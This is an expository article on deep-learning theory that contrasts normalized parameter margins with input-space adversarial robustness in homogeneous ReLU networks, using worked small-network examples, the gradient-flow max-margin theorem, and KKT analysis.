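# Parameter-space margins and input-space robustness in homogeneous neural networks

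## What are the two margins?

The margin of a classifier measures how far its decisions on a set of examples are from changing. For neural networks, the term covers two easily confused quantities. The parameter margin compares the network's outputs on its training examples with the size of its weights. The input margin is the distance from an example to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce error. Lyu and Li (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that it also tends to increase the parameter margin for a large class of networks. An adversarial attack alters an input slightly so that the network misclassifies it, and the input margin determines how small that alteration can be.

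The parameter-space and input-space margins coincide for linear classifiers. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that maximizing the parameter-space margin can conflict with robustness even in networks with one hidden layer. The hypothesis that margin maximization also makes networks resistant to attack is widespread, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026).

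### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network turns x into a single number f(θ; x), where θ stands for the list of all its adjustable parameters, and the sign of that number is the predicted class. A common small example is the two-layer ReLU network:

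f(θ; x) = Σⱼ vⱼ [wⱼ·x + bⱼ]₊

Here [z]₊, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term of the sum is one hidden neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs with weights wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by an output weight vⱼ. The parameters θ are all the w's, b's and v's. The output is a piecewise linear function of x, and each kink lies where some neuron switches on or off.

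The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which f(θ; x) = 0. When the input is a single number, the boundary is usually one point or a few points on a line. For images, it is a surface in a space with one dimension per pixel.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that carries an input across this boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reserves the term for the smallest such change. In its experiments on GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, the average perturbation was about 0.2% as long as the image, with both treated as vectors.

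Whether δ is small depends on the norm, the rule used to measure its size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to ε at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivate the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of digital images. An image that stores 8 bits per pixel discards all differences finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to them.

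The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. It determines how far a perturbation of size ε can move a weighted sum w·x. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the sum by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best attack moves along w and changes the sum by ε‖w‖₂. The factor multiplying ε is called the dual norm, and it is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations δ of size at most 1. So ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) gives the general rule that ℓp is dual to ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

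With n weights of typical magnitude m, the ℓ∞ attack moves the sum by εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Shifting every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.25 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25 × 28 = 7, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 allows much larger perturbations than an ℓ2 limit of 0.25.

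### Homogeneity

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L, whatever the input:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x)

The two-layer network above has order 2, so tripling every parameter multiplies its output by 3² = 9. The sum inside each neuron triples to 3w·x + 3b. ReLU preserves positive scaling, so [3z]₊ = 3[z]₊ and the neuron's activity also triples. The output weight triples too, so the neuron's contribution grows ninefold. For example, a neuron with w = 2, b = −1 and v = 1 outputs 1·[2 − 1]₊ = 1 at x = 1. After tripling, it outputs 3·[6 − 3]₊ = 9.

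Each additional layer without biases contributes another factor of c, so the order of a bias-free ReLU network equals its number of layers. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the usual conditions for homogeneity in ReLU networks, which are no skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer unchanged) and no biases, except perhaps in the first hidden layer. Convolutional layers, the standard building block of image classifiers, are allowed.

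First-layer biases preserve homogeneity because they are added to w·x, and the input x contains no parameters, so both terms scale at the same rate. A bias in a later layer scales more slowly than the term it is added to. Suppose the hidden layer of a two-layer network contributes 1 at some input and an output bias contributes −2, for a total of −1. Tripling all the parameters turns these into 9 and −6, for a total of +3. The predicted class flips, so rescaling has moved the decision boundary, which cannot happen in a homogeneous network.

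The first-layer biases are worth keeping. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) points out that a ReLU network with no biases is also homogeneous of degree 1 in its input, so doubling x doubles the output. Its predicted class is therefore constant along any ray from the origin, and if the input is a single number, the class can change only at zero.

The definition refers to the parameters that training adjusts. If the designer freezes the output weights v and trains only the hidden layer, tripling the trained parameters triples the output, and the order drops from 2 to 1. In both small networks below, only the hidden layer is trained.

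Many practical networks are not homogeneous because residual connections, biases in later layers and normalization layers break the scaling rule. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, generalize the rule by letting different parameters scale at different rates. In the example with an output bias, multiplying that bias by 9 and every other parameter by 3 multiplies the output by exactly 9. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, instead require only that the departure from homogeneity grow more slowly than the output as the weights grow. Their condition covers networks with residual connections and many other activation functions. Still, most of the theory on margins and robustness assumes exact homogeneity.

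### From the output margin to the parameter margin

The output margin of a network at an example (x, y) is y f(θ; x), the label times the output. It is positive exactly when the network classifies the example correctly. In a homogeneous network, the size of this raw margin does not indicate how safe the decision is.

Suppose a two-layer network classifies every training example correctly and its smallest output margin is 0.01. Multiplying all parameters by 10 raises that margin to 1, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to 100. The sign of the output stays the same at every input, so the decision boundary does not move and every adversarial perturbation that worked before still works. Vardi and colleagues also observe that robustness depends only on the direction θ/‖θ‖ of the parameter vector. During training, the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(θ; x))), keeps falling as the output margin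 grows, so once the network fits the data, gradient descent can always reduce the loss further by making the weights larger.

The remedy is to divide out the effect of scale. For training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the parameter margin is

min over i of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L

where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the whole parameter vector. Multiplying θ by c multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same c^L, so the ratio stays put. Put differently, the parameter margin is the smallest output margin that remains after shrinking or stretching the parameter vector to length 1. Lyu and Li call it the normalized margin, the name that most of the literature uses.

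When Lyu and Li plot margins during the training of image classifiers, they mostly divide by the product of the layers' lengths instead of by a power of the total length. This normalization is also unaffected by rescaling, but it gives different values, so margins from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same denominator.

### The input margin

At a single example (x, y), the input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction wrong:

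min ‖δ‖ such that sign f(θ; x + δ) ≠ y

The input margin of a data set is the smallest of these distances over its examples. Smorodinsky and colleagues call it the robustness margin, and Lyu and Li call the distance at one example that example's robustness.

The parameter margin depends only on the length of θ and the outputs at the training points. The input margin depends on where the boundary runs and on the norm used to measure distance to it, and the output at x affects it only through its sign. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) compare output-space and input-space margins in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* and warn that "despite similar naming, the two are very different".

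The two margins also differ in how easy they are to measure. Running the network once on each training example gives the output margins exactly, as Elsayed and colleagues note, while computing the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable. Researchers therefore estimate the input margin by attacking the network. An attack that succeeds at distance r proves that the input margin is at most r, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the margin is larger than r, because a better attack might succeed.

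DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to where that approximation crosses zero, and repeats until the class changes. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, it found perturbations averaging 0.2 times the length of the image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step and requires less computation, needed 1.0 times the length. Anyone who relied on the single-step attack would have overestimated the network's robustness fivefold. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) gives a partial check for the ℓ2 norm. The shortest path to the boundary must meet it at a right angle, so a perturbation that meets it at any other angle is not the shortest.

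### Training points and test points

The parameter margin is defined only on training examples, and theorems about it naturally lead to statements about input margins at those examples. Vardi and colleagues, for instance, define a network as robust with respect to a given list of inputs. In practice, an attacker is more likely to start from an input that was not in the training set.

Robustness at the training points only partly carries over to new points. If a test point lies within distance r of a training point with the same label, and the input margin at the training point is m, then the input margin at the test point is at least m − r. This follows from the triangle inequality, because every misclassified input is at least m from the training point, which is at most r from the test point. The bound gives no guarantee when r exceeds m. For example, if the decision boundary on a line is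 at 0 and the training points are at −1 and +1, both training points have an input margin of 1. A positive-class test point at 0.1 has an input margin of only 0.1, and one at −0.1 is misclassified.

Lyu and Li assign a misclassified test point a robustness of 0, so a single test error makes the minimum over the test set zero, which would make the minimum useless for comparing networks. They instead report the robust accuracy at ε, which is the share of test points that are correctly classified and lie farther than a chosen ε from the boundary.

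### Both margins in a small network

Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network small enough to compute everything by hand. It has one input number and two hidden neurons, with the output weights frozen at +1 and −1:

f(θ; x) = [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊

The training set consists of x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. Only w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂ are trainable, so the order is 1 and the parameter margin is the smaller of the two output margins divided by ‖θ‖. The largest possible input margin is 1, which is achieved when the boundary is at the midpoint x = 0.

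Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, approaches the direction of Network A in the table once it has fitted both points. Networks B and C have the same four parameters set to other values, chosen for comparison.

| Network | (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) | Smallest output margin | ‖θ‖ | Parameter margin | Boundary | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
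| A | (½, ½, −½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| C | (2, 2, −3, 3) | 4 | 5.10 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The entries for C are calculated as follows. At x = 1, the first neuron gives 2 + 2 = 4 and the second gives [−3 + 3]₊ = 0, so the output is 4. At x = −1, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 6, so the output is −6 and the output margin is 6. Dividing the smaller output margin, 4, by ‖θ‖ = √(4 + 4 + 9 + 9) ≈ 5.10 gives a parameter margin of 0.78. Between the two points, both neurons are active and the output is 5x − 1, which crosses zero at x = 0.2. The nearer training point, x = 1, is 0.8 away from this crossing.

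C has by far the largest raw output margin but the smallest input margin. Dividing by ‖θ‖ helps by ranking A first, but the two orderings still disagree because C has a larger parameter margin than B and a smaller input margin. A and B compute the same function, f = x, everywhere between the two training points. B has a larger parameter norm because each of its neurons has its kink at 0, whereas each of A's neurons has its kink at the opposite training point, so A's biases supply part of the output.

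None of this is bad news for robustness in this particular problem, because A is the best network by both measures. The same holds in an example that no linear classifier can solve. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, place points at −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, and train the network

f(θ; x) = [wx + b]₊ + [−wx + b]₊ + g

which again has order 1. An output bias g does no harm here, since with frozen output weights every term scales at the same rate. The parameters (w, b, g) = (2, 0, −1) achieve the largest possible parameter margin. The output is then 2|x| − 1, which equals 1 at the two outer points and −1 in the middle, so all three output margins are 1 and the parameter margin is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The boundary lies at x = −½ and x = ½, and the input margin is ½. No classifier of any kind could do better, because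 neighbouring points with opposite labels are only a distance of 1 apart.

In both examples, the network with the largest parameter margin also has the largest input margin. But these examples have only two or three training points, all on a line, so there are very few places the boundary can be. With thousands of input dimensions, the boundary can pass close to a training point in directions in which the training set has no examples. The parameter margin may not reflect this, because it depends only on the outputs at the training points and the length of θ. When does a large value of one margin imply a large value of the other?

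## What does gradient descent maximize in a homogeneous network?

If training continues after a homogeneous network has fitted its data, the weights keep growing, but their direction converges. Lyu and Li identified the possible limiting directions, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that training converges to one of them. That direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the parameter margin, which does not guarantee that it has the largest possible margin.

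### The theorem

Write qᵢ for the output margin yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) of the i-th training example, and let the total loss 𝓛 be the sum of ℓ(qᵢ) over all n examples. The combined theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous of some order L.
- The loss ℓ(q) is the exponential loss e^(−q) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−q)).
- At some time t₀, the total loss is below ℓ(0), which is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the logistic loss.

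If the total loss is below the threshold ℓ(0), the network classifies every training example correctly. The terms of the sum are all positive, so each one is also below ℓ(0), and ℓ(q) is below ℓ(0) only when q is positive. However, a network can classify every example correctly while its loss is still above the threshold. If 100 examples all have an output margin of 1, the total exponential loss is 100/e ≈ 37, so the weights have to grow before the theorem applies. At an output margin of 5, the total is about 0.67, which is below ℓ(0) = 1.

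Under gradient flow, three things then happen as time goes on:

- The loss tends to zero and the length ‖θ‖ tends to infinity, though only as a power of the logarithm of training time.
- The direction θ/‖θ‖ converges to a limit.
- That limit is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem, which is to minimize ½‖θ‖² while keeping every output margin at 1 or more.

The theorem makes no assumption about the network's width or the data distribution. As Vardi notes, it holds for every starting point from which gradient flow reaches a small enough loss. Different starting points can still lead to different KKT points.

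Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the direction is a KKT direction, but the direction could still move among several of them forever. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles endlessly. Ji and Telgarsky rule out such behaviour by assuming that the network is "definable", a technical condition satisfied by networks composed of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. For these networks, they prove that the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges. Each training example's output margin, divided by ‖θ‖^L, therefore converges as well.

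They also plotted these normalized margins for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The margins stabilized in a bias-free version of the image classifier AlexNet, which is homogeneous of order 5, and also in DenseNet, which the theorem doesn't cover because it has skip connections and biases.

The results are less complete for real training, which takes finite steps, usually on random batches of examples. Lyu and Li's version for gradient descent requires the output to be twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, which allows activations such as z² but excludes ReLU. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) covers ReLU networks trained on random batches with a constant step size, and proves that the direction of the parameters approaches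 the set of KKT directions. But it assumes that the parameter margin eventually stays above some positive level, whereas Lyu and Li only need the loss to be small at one moment.

### Why the smallest output margins dominate

For the exponential loss, gradient flow moves the parameters with velocity

−∇𝓛 = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) ∇qᵢ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Each training example contributes the direction that raises its own output margin fastest, multiplied by e^(−qᵢ). An example with a small output margin therefore counts for more than one with a large output margin.

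The imbalance grows as the parameters grow. Suppose two examples have output margins of 1 and 2. The first example then has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the second. If the parameters grow until all outputs are ten times larger, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio becomes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. In the long run, only examples with output margins at or very near the minimum still affect the direction of θ.

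The logistic loss behaves in the same way, because its weighting factor, 1/(1 + e^q), is almost equal to e^(−q) when q is large. A loss with a heavier tail behaves differently. For example, if ℓ(q) were 1/q for large q, the weighting factor would be 1/q², and the ratio between the two examples' weights would be 4 at either scale. Vardi's survey confirms that losses with polynomial tails have a different implicit bias, meaning a preference among solutions that comes from the training method alone.

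### The smoothed margin

The parameter margin itself can dip briefly during training. To prove that its overall trend is upward, Lyu and Li replace the smallest output margin with a quantity computed from the loss:

smoothed margin = log(1/𝓛) / ‖θ‖^L

This formula is for the exponential loss. For the logistic loss, the numerator is instead the output margin q at which ℓ(q) equals the total loss.

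The numerator is close to the smallest output margin, q_min. The total loss is at least its largest term, e^(−q_min), and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms gives

q_min − log n ≤ log(1/𝓛) ≤ q_min

The error is therefore at most log n, however large the margins are. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, log n is about 10.8, so when the smallest output margin reaches 1,000, the smoothed margin is within about 1% of the parameter margin. The gap goes to zero as ‖θ‖ goes to infinity.

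The smoothed margin never decreases after t₀. To see why, we write ρ for ‖θ‖ and split the velocity of θ into two perpendicular parts. One part points along θ and lengthens it at speed r. The other turns θ at speed u without changing its length.

1. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, r² + u².
2. Homogeneity ties the lengthening to the output margins. Differentiating qᵢ(cθ) = c^L qᵢ(θ) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives θ·∇qᵢ = L qᵢ. Weighting by e^(−qᵢ) and summing over the examples gives ρr = L Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) qᵢ. Since every qᵢ is at least log(1/𝓛), it follows that ρr ≥ L 𝓛 log(1/𝓛).
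3. The numerator log(1/𝓛) grows at the relative rate (r² + u²) / (𝓛 log(1/𝓛)). By step 2, this is at least L(r² + u²)/(ρr), which equals Lr/ρ + Lu²/(ρr).
4. The denominator ρ^L grows at the relative rate Lr/ρ. Subtracting this leaves a relative growth rate of at least Lu²/(ρr) for the smoothed margin, which is never negative.

So lengthening θ does not lower the smoothed margin, and any turning raises it.

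The rest of the theorem follows from the fact that the smoothed margin never decreases after t₀. Because it stays at or above its value at t₀, Lyu and Li can bound the gradient from below and show that the loss tends to zero. A homogeneous network's outputs on a fixed training set are at most a constant times ‖θ‖^L, so ‖θ‖ must tend to infinity as the loss tends to zero. The same constant bounds the smoothed margin from above. Since the smoothed margin is bounded and never decreases, it converges, and the parameter margin converges to the same value.

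The upper bound on the smoothed margin also limits how much θ can turn. Since ‖θ‖ grows without bound while the smoothed margin can rise only a finite amount, there are arbitrarily late times when θ lengthens almost without turning, so its velocity is nearly parallel to θ. Lyu and Li show that the parameters at those times nearly satisfy the KKT conditions.

For example, suppose training starts from network C in the earlier table, with parameters (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (2, 2, −3, 3). Its output margins are 4 at x = 1 and 6 at x = −1, so the example at x = 1 has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the example at x = −1. Only the first neuron is active at x = 1, so it initially grows 7.4 times as fast as the second. By the time w₁ and b₁ reach 3, w₂ and b₂ are about −3.31 and 3.31. The smoothed margin has risen from 0.76 to 0.88 and the parameter margin from 0.78 to 0.95, while the boundary has moved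 from 0.2 to 0.05, close to the midpoint. But C is an unusually favourable start. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the boundary approaches the midpoint much more slowly from almost all other starts.

### Small weights and large margins

The max-margin problem does not mention the parameter margin by name:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example i

Minimizing ‖θ‖ subject to every output margin being at least 1 is equivalent to maximizing the parameter margin. Rescaling a θ that classifies every training example correctly changes neither its predictions nor its parameter margin, so we can scale it until its smallest output margin is exactly 1. This gives the shortest vector in that direction that meets the constraints. The parameter margin is the smallest output margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, so at this scale it equals 1/‖θ‖^L. The shortest vector that meets the constraints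 therefore has the largest parameter margin.

In the earlier table, A and B are already at this scale. C has to shrink by a factor of 4, to (½, ½, −¾, ¾). Its length is then 1.27, less than B's 1.41, so C has a larger parameter margin than B.

The length here is Euclidean because the theorem concerns plain gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers other optimizers, for which the problem is the same but with a different norm of θ.

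### The KKT conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the rule that the gradient is zero at a minimum to problems with inequality constraints. For the max-margin problem, they require a number λᵢ for each training example such that

- every output margin qᵢ is at least 1;
- θ = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇qᵢ;
- every λᵢ is zero or positive;
- λᵢ = 0 whenever qᵢ is greater than 1.

The equation for θ closely resembles the formula for its velocity under gradient flow. When θ grows without changing direction, its velocity is parallel to θ, so θ is proportional to Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) ∇qᵢ. Rescaling the factors e^(−qᵢ) gives the λᵢ. These vanish for all examples whose output margins stay above the minimum by a fixed proportion, since those examples lose their influence exponentially fast.

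For a two-layer ReLU network with first-layer biases, f(θ; x) = Σⱼ vⱼ [wⱼ·x + bⱼ]₊, the equation for θ splits into one equation for each kind of parameter:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ

bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ

vⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ [wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ]₊

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at example i and 0 if inactive. If the example lies exactly at the neuron's kink, sᵢⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1, because the ReLU has no unique slope there. Vardi and colleagues start their robustness analysis from the equations for wⱼ and bⱼ.

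Each neuron's weight vector is thus a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. An input enters with a positive sign if its label matches the sign of vⱼ and a negative sign otherwise. Only examples with an output margin of exactly 1 contribute to the sum, like the support vectors of a support vector machine, the classical max-margin linear classifier. Deleting any other example from the training set would leave θ a KKT point.

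The equations also imply that each neuron's incoming weights and bias, taken as one vector, have the same length as its output weight. Multiplying the equation for wⱼ by wⱼ and the equation for bⱼ by bⱼ, then adding the results, gives ‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ² = vⱼ².

The three networks from the earlier table show how restrictive the conditions are. Their output weights are frozen at +1 and −1, so only the equations for wⱼ and bⱼ apply.

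- Network A, (½, ½, −½, ½), satisfies them with λ = ½ for both examples. The first neuron gets its weight and bias from x = 1, and the second gets its own from x = −1.
- Network B, (1, 0, −1, 0), fails. Only x = 1 activates its first neuron, and that example adds equal amounts to w₁ and b₁, which cannot produce 1 and 0.
- Network C, rescaled to (½, ½, −¾, ¾), fails because its output margin at x = −1 is 1.5, so that example must have λ = 0. The remaining example, x = 1, adds equal amounts to w₂ and b₂, which cannot produce −¾ and ¾.

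Smorodinsky and colleagues check every case and show that A is the only KKT direction in this problem. The best solution must satisfy the KKT conditions, so A also has the largest parameter margin of any network of this form.

### KKT points that are not optima

Most problems have several KKT points. Lyu and Li prove that the KKT conditions are necessary for the largest parameter margin. The conditions would also be sufficient if the constraints defined a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier, but the constraints of a nonlinear network generally do not.

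Lyu and Li also show that the limiting direction, being a KKT point, is exactly the max-margin direction of a linear model. This model's output is a linear function of θ whose coefficients are the gradients ∇qᵢ, frozen at the limiting direction. But a linear model cannot represent neurons switching on or off, and a network that used its neurons differently might have a larger margin.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. The network has two hidden neurons and no biases. Suppose that at the start, the first neuron is active at both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second neuron is inactive at both. The second neuron then receives no gradient and never changes. All the growth goes to the first neuron, and gradient flow converges to the direction of the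 KKT point

w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), v₂ = 0

Both output margins equal 2 × (2 × ¼) = 1. The squared length is 4 + 4 = 8. The order is 2, so the parameter margin is 1/8 = 0.125.

A better network assigns one neuron to each input. Each neuron's weight vector points at its own input, and the neuron is inactive at the other because the inputs are about 152° apart. Output margins of 1 then require a squared length of only 3.88, so the parameter margin is 0.258, more than twice as large.

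The KKT point is not even a local optimum. Shortening w₁ by a small amount t, while tilting it towards one input to keep that output margin at 1, reduces the squared length by about 4t. The output at the other input falls by t, but a small second neuron can restore it while adding only about 1.94t to the squared length. The total decreases, so there are better networks arbitrarily close to the KKT point. Gradient flow does not reach them because the second neuron is inactive at both inputs throughout training.

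Such a KKT point can be arbitrarily bad. If the inputs are (1, h) and (−1, h), the one-neuron solution has squared length 2/h, while the two-neuron solution has squared length at most 4. At h = 0.01, the one-neuron solution's parameter margin is 50 times smaller than the two-neuron solution's.

In this example, the poor KKT point also has a smaller input margin. The one-neuron network's output falls to zero wherever the second coordinate is zero, only ¼ away from either input. For the two-neuron network, the nearest input with zero output is the origin, 1.03 away. Neither network ever produces a negative output, because there are no negative examples, so the margin here is the distance to zero output.

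Vardi, Shamir and Srebro prove that standard random initialization has a fixed positive probability of producing the starting configuration that leads to such a point. For these two inputs and Gaussian initial weights, the probability calculated from the geometry is about 0.6%, counting both assignments of the neurons. For most of their other counterexamples, they choose the starting point by hand and do not estimate how likely a random one is to behave similarly. The examples therefore refute any general claim that gradient flow maximizes the parameter margin, but they do not show that large failures are common.

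The guarantees they establish depend heavily on the architecture:

| Network | What the limit of gradient flow must be |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU, fully connected | KKT point, possibly not a local optimum |
| The same, if no hidden neuron's input is exactly zero at any training example | Local optimum, possibly not global |
| Two-layer convolutional, even if no hidden neuron's input is zero | KKT point, possibly not a local optimum |

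The condition on zero inputs fails in the two-input example because the second neuron's limiting weights are all zero. Even when every neuron has some nonzero weight, the limit may not be a local optimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro construct a four-neuron ReLU network where this happens.

Ji and Telgarsky prove a nearly global guarantee for a two-layer network with squared ReLU activations and fixed output signs. It requires that, at some time during training, each neuron's direction is within a distance ε of its final direction, and every possible direction is within ε of a neuron direction of each output sign. For inputs of length at most 1, the limiting parameter margin is then within 4ε of the best margin an infinitely wide network could achieve. The number of neurons needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the input dimension, so this condition can't be met in practice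 for images.

### The input margin is not in the problem

Even a global optimum of the max-margin problem is not guaranteed to have a large input margin. Like the parameter margin, the problem involves only the norm of θ and the network's outputs at the training inputs, so it does not measure how close those inputs are to the decision boundary.

In the limit, the KKT conditions imply that every wⱼ in a two-layer ReLU network is a linear combination of training inputs with output margin 1. If a perturbation δ is orthogonal to all of those inputs, then wⱼ·δ = 0 for every neuron, so an attack in that direction can't change the output.

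Even this protection is incomplete during training. Each update to wⱼ is a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of wⱼ at right angles to all of them. That part keeps its random initial value and becomes negligible only as the rest of the weights outgrow it, which happens slowly because ‖θ‖ grows slowly.

Perturbations that are combinations of the training inputs have no such protection. In those directions, the boundary lies wherever the smallest-norm θ that satisfies the constraints puts it.

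## Why are the two margins often taken to be the same?

For a linear classifier without a bias, the parameter margin and the ℓ2 input margin are equal, and gradient descent maximizes both. Much of the intuition about margins in neural networks comes from this case. However, the equality depends on the norm even for linear classifiers, and it generally doesn't hold for networks with nonlinear neurons.

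### Linear classifiers

The classifier f(w; x) = w·x has only the weights w as parameters and is homogeneous of order 1 in them. Its parameter margin is the smallest value of y w·x / ‖w‖₂ over the training examples.

Now consider the distance from a correctly classified x to the boundary w·x = 0. The best attack of ℓ2 length r changes the output by r‖w‖₂. The prediction can't flip until r‖w‖₂ reaches the output margin y w·x, so the distance is

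y w·x / ‖w‖₂

For example, let w = (3, 4), x = (2, 1) and y = +1. The output is 10 and ‖w‖₂ is 5, so x is 10/5 = 2 from the boundary. Moving x a distance of 2 in the direction opposite to w gives (0.8, −0.6), where the output is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

The distance formula is identical to the parameter margin at that example, and the two quantities share a name. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the robustness radius of a linear classifier as "exactly a normalized margin", and Lyu and Li also call the parameter margin the normalized margin.

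Gradient descent finds the linear classifier for which this distance is largest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied training sets that some linear classifier separates without error. They proved that, for losses with an exponential tail and a small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

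Here ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, which is the shortest w that gives every training example an output margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and grows no faster than log log t for the rest, so the first term eventually dominates and the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ from any starting point. This convergence is slow, and the gap to the best possible margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

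Ordinary training produces the linear classifier that is most robust to ℓ2 attacks on its training examples, even though the loss contains no term for distance or weight length. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that ordinary training achieves this robustness without extra computation, unlike adversarial training, which trains on perturbed examples.

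Adding a trainable bias makes the two margins differ, even in a linear model. If f(x) = w·x + b, the parameter norm includes b, but the distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, which divides by the norm of w alone. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then minimizes ‖w‖² + b², while the usual support vector machine minimizes only ‖w‖².

The difference can be large. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with a negative example at −1 and a positive example at 9. The midpoint, 4, is the boundary with the largest input margin, which is 5. Gradient descent converges to the direction of w = 0.5, b = −0.5, whose boundary is at 1 and whose input margin is 2. The midpoint classifier, w = 0.2, b = −0.8, has a smaller parameter margin (1.21 against 1.41) because it needs a larger bias. Faghri and colleagues suggest subtracting the mean of the data before training. This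 moves the two examples to −5 and 5, and gradient descent then finds the midpoint.

### The equality depends on the norm

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can change w·x by up to r‖w‖₁, so the ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary w·x = 0 is

y w·x / ‖w‖₁

For a linear classifier, an input's distance to the decision boundary in any norm is its output margin divided by the dual norm of w. It follows that the linear classifier with the largest input margin in a given norm is the one that minimizes the dual norm of w while keeping every output margin at 1 or more, a result Faghri and colleagues restate from robust optimization. Gradient descent minimizes ‖w‖₂, so it maximizes the ℓ2 input margin and may leave the ℓ∞ input margin well below its maximum.

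Suppose the training set consists of (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. The table compares two classifiers that separate them. The distances are the same for both examples, by symmetry.

| Weights w | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| (1, 0) | 2/1 = 2 | 2/1 = 2 |

Gradient descent converges to the direction (2, 1), which is best against ℓ2 attacks. The direction (1, 0) is better against ℓ∞ attacks because an attacker gains nothing by changing the second coordinate.

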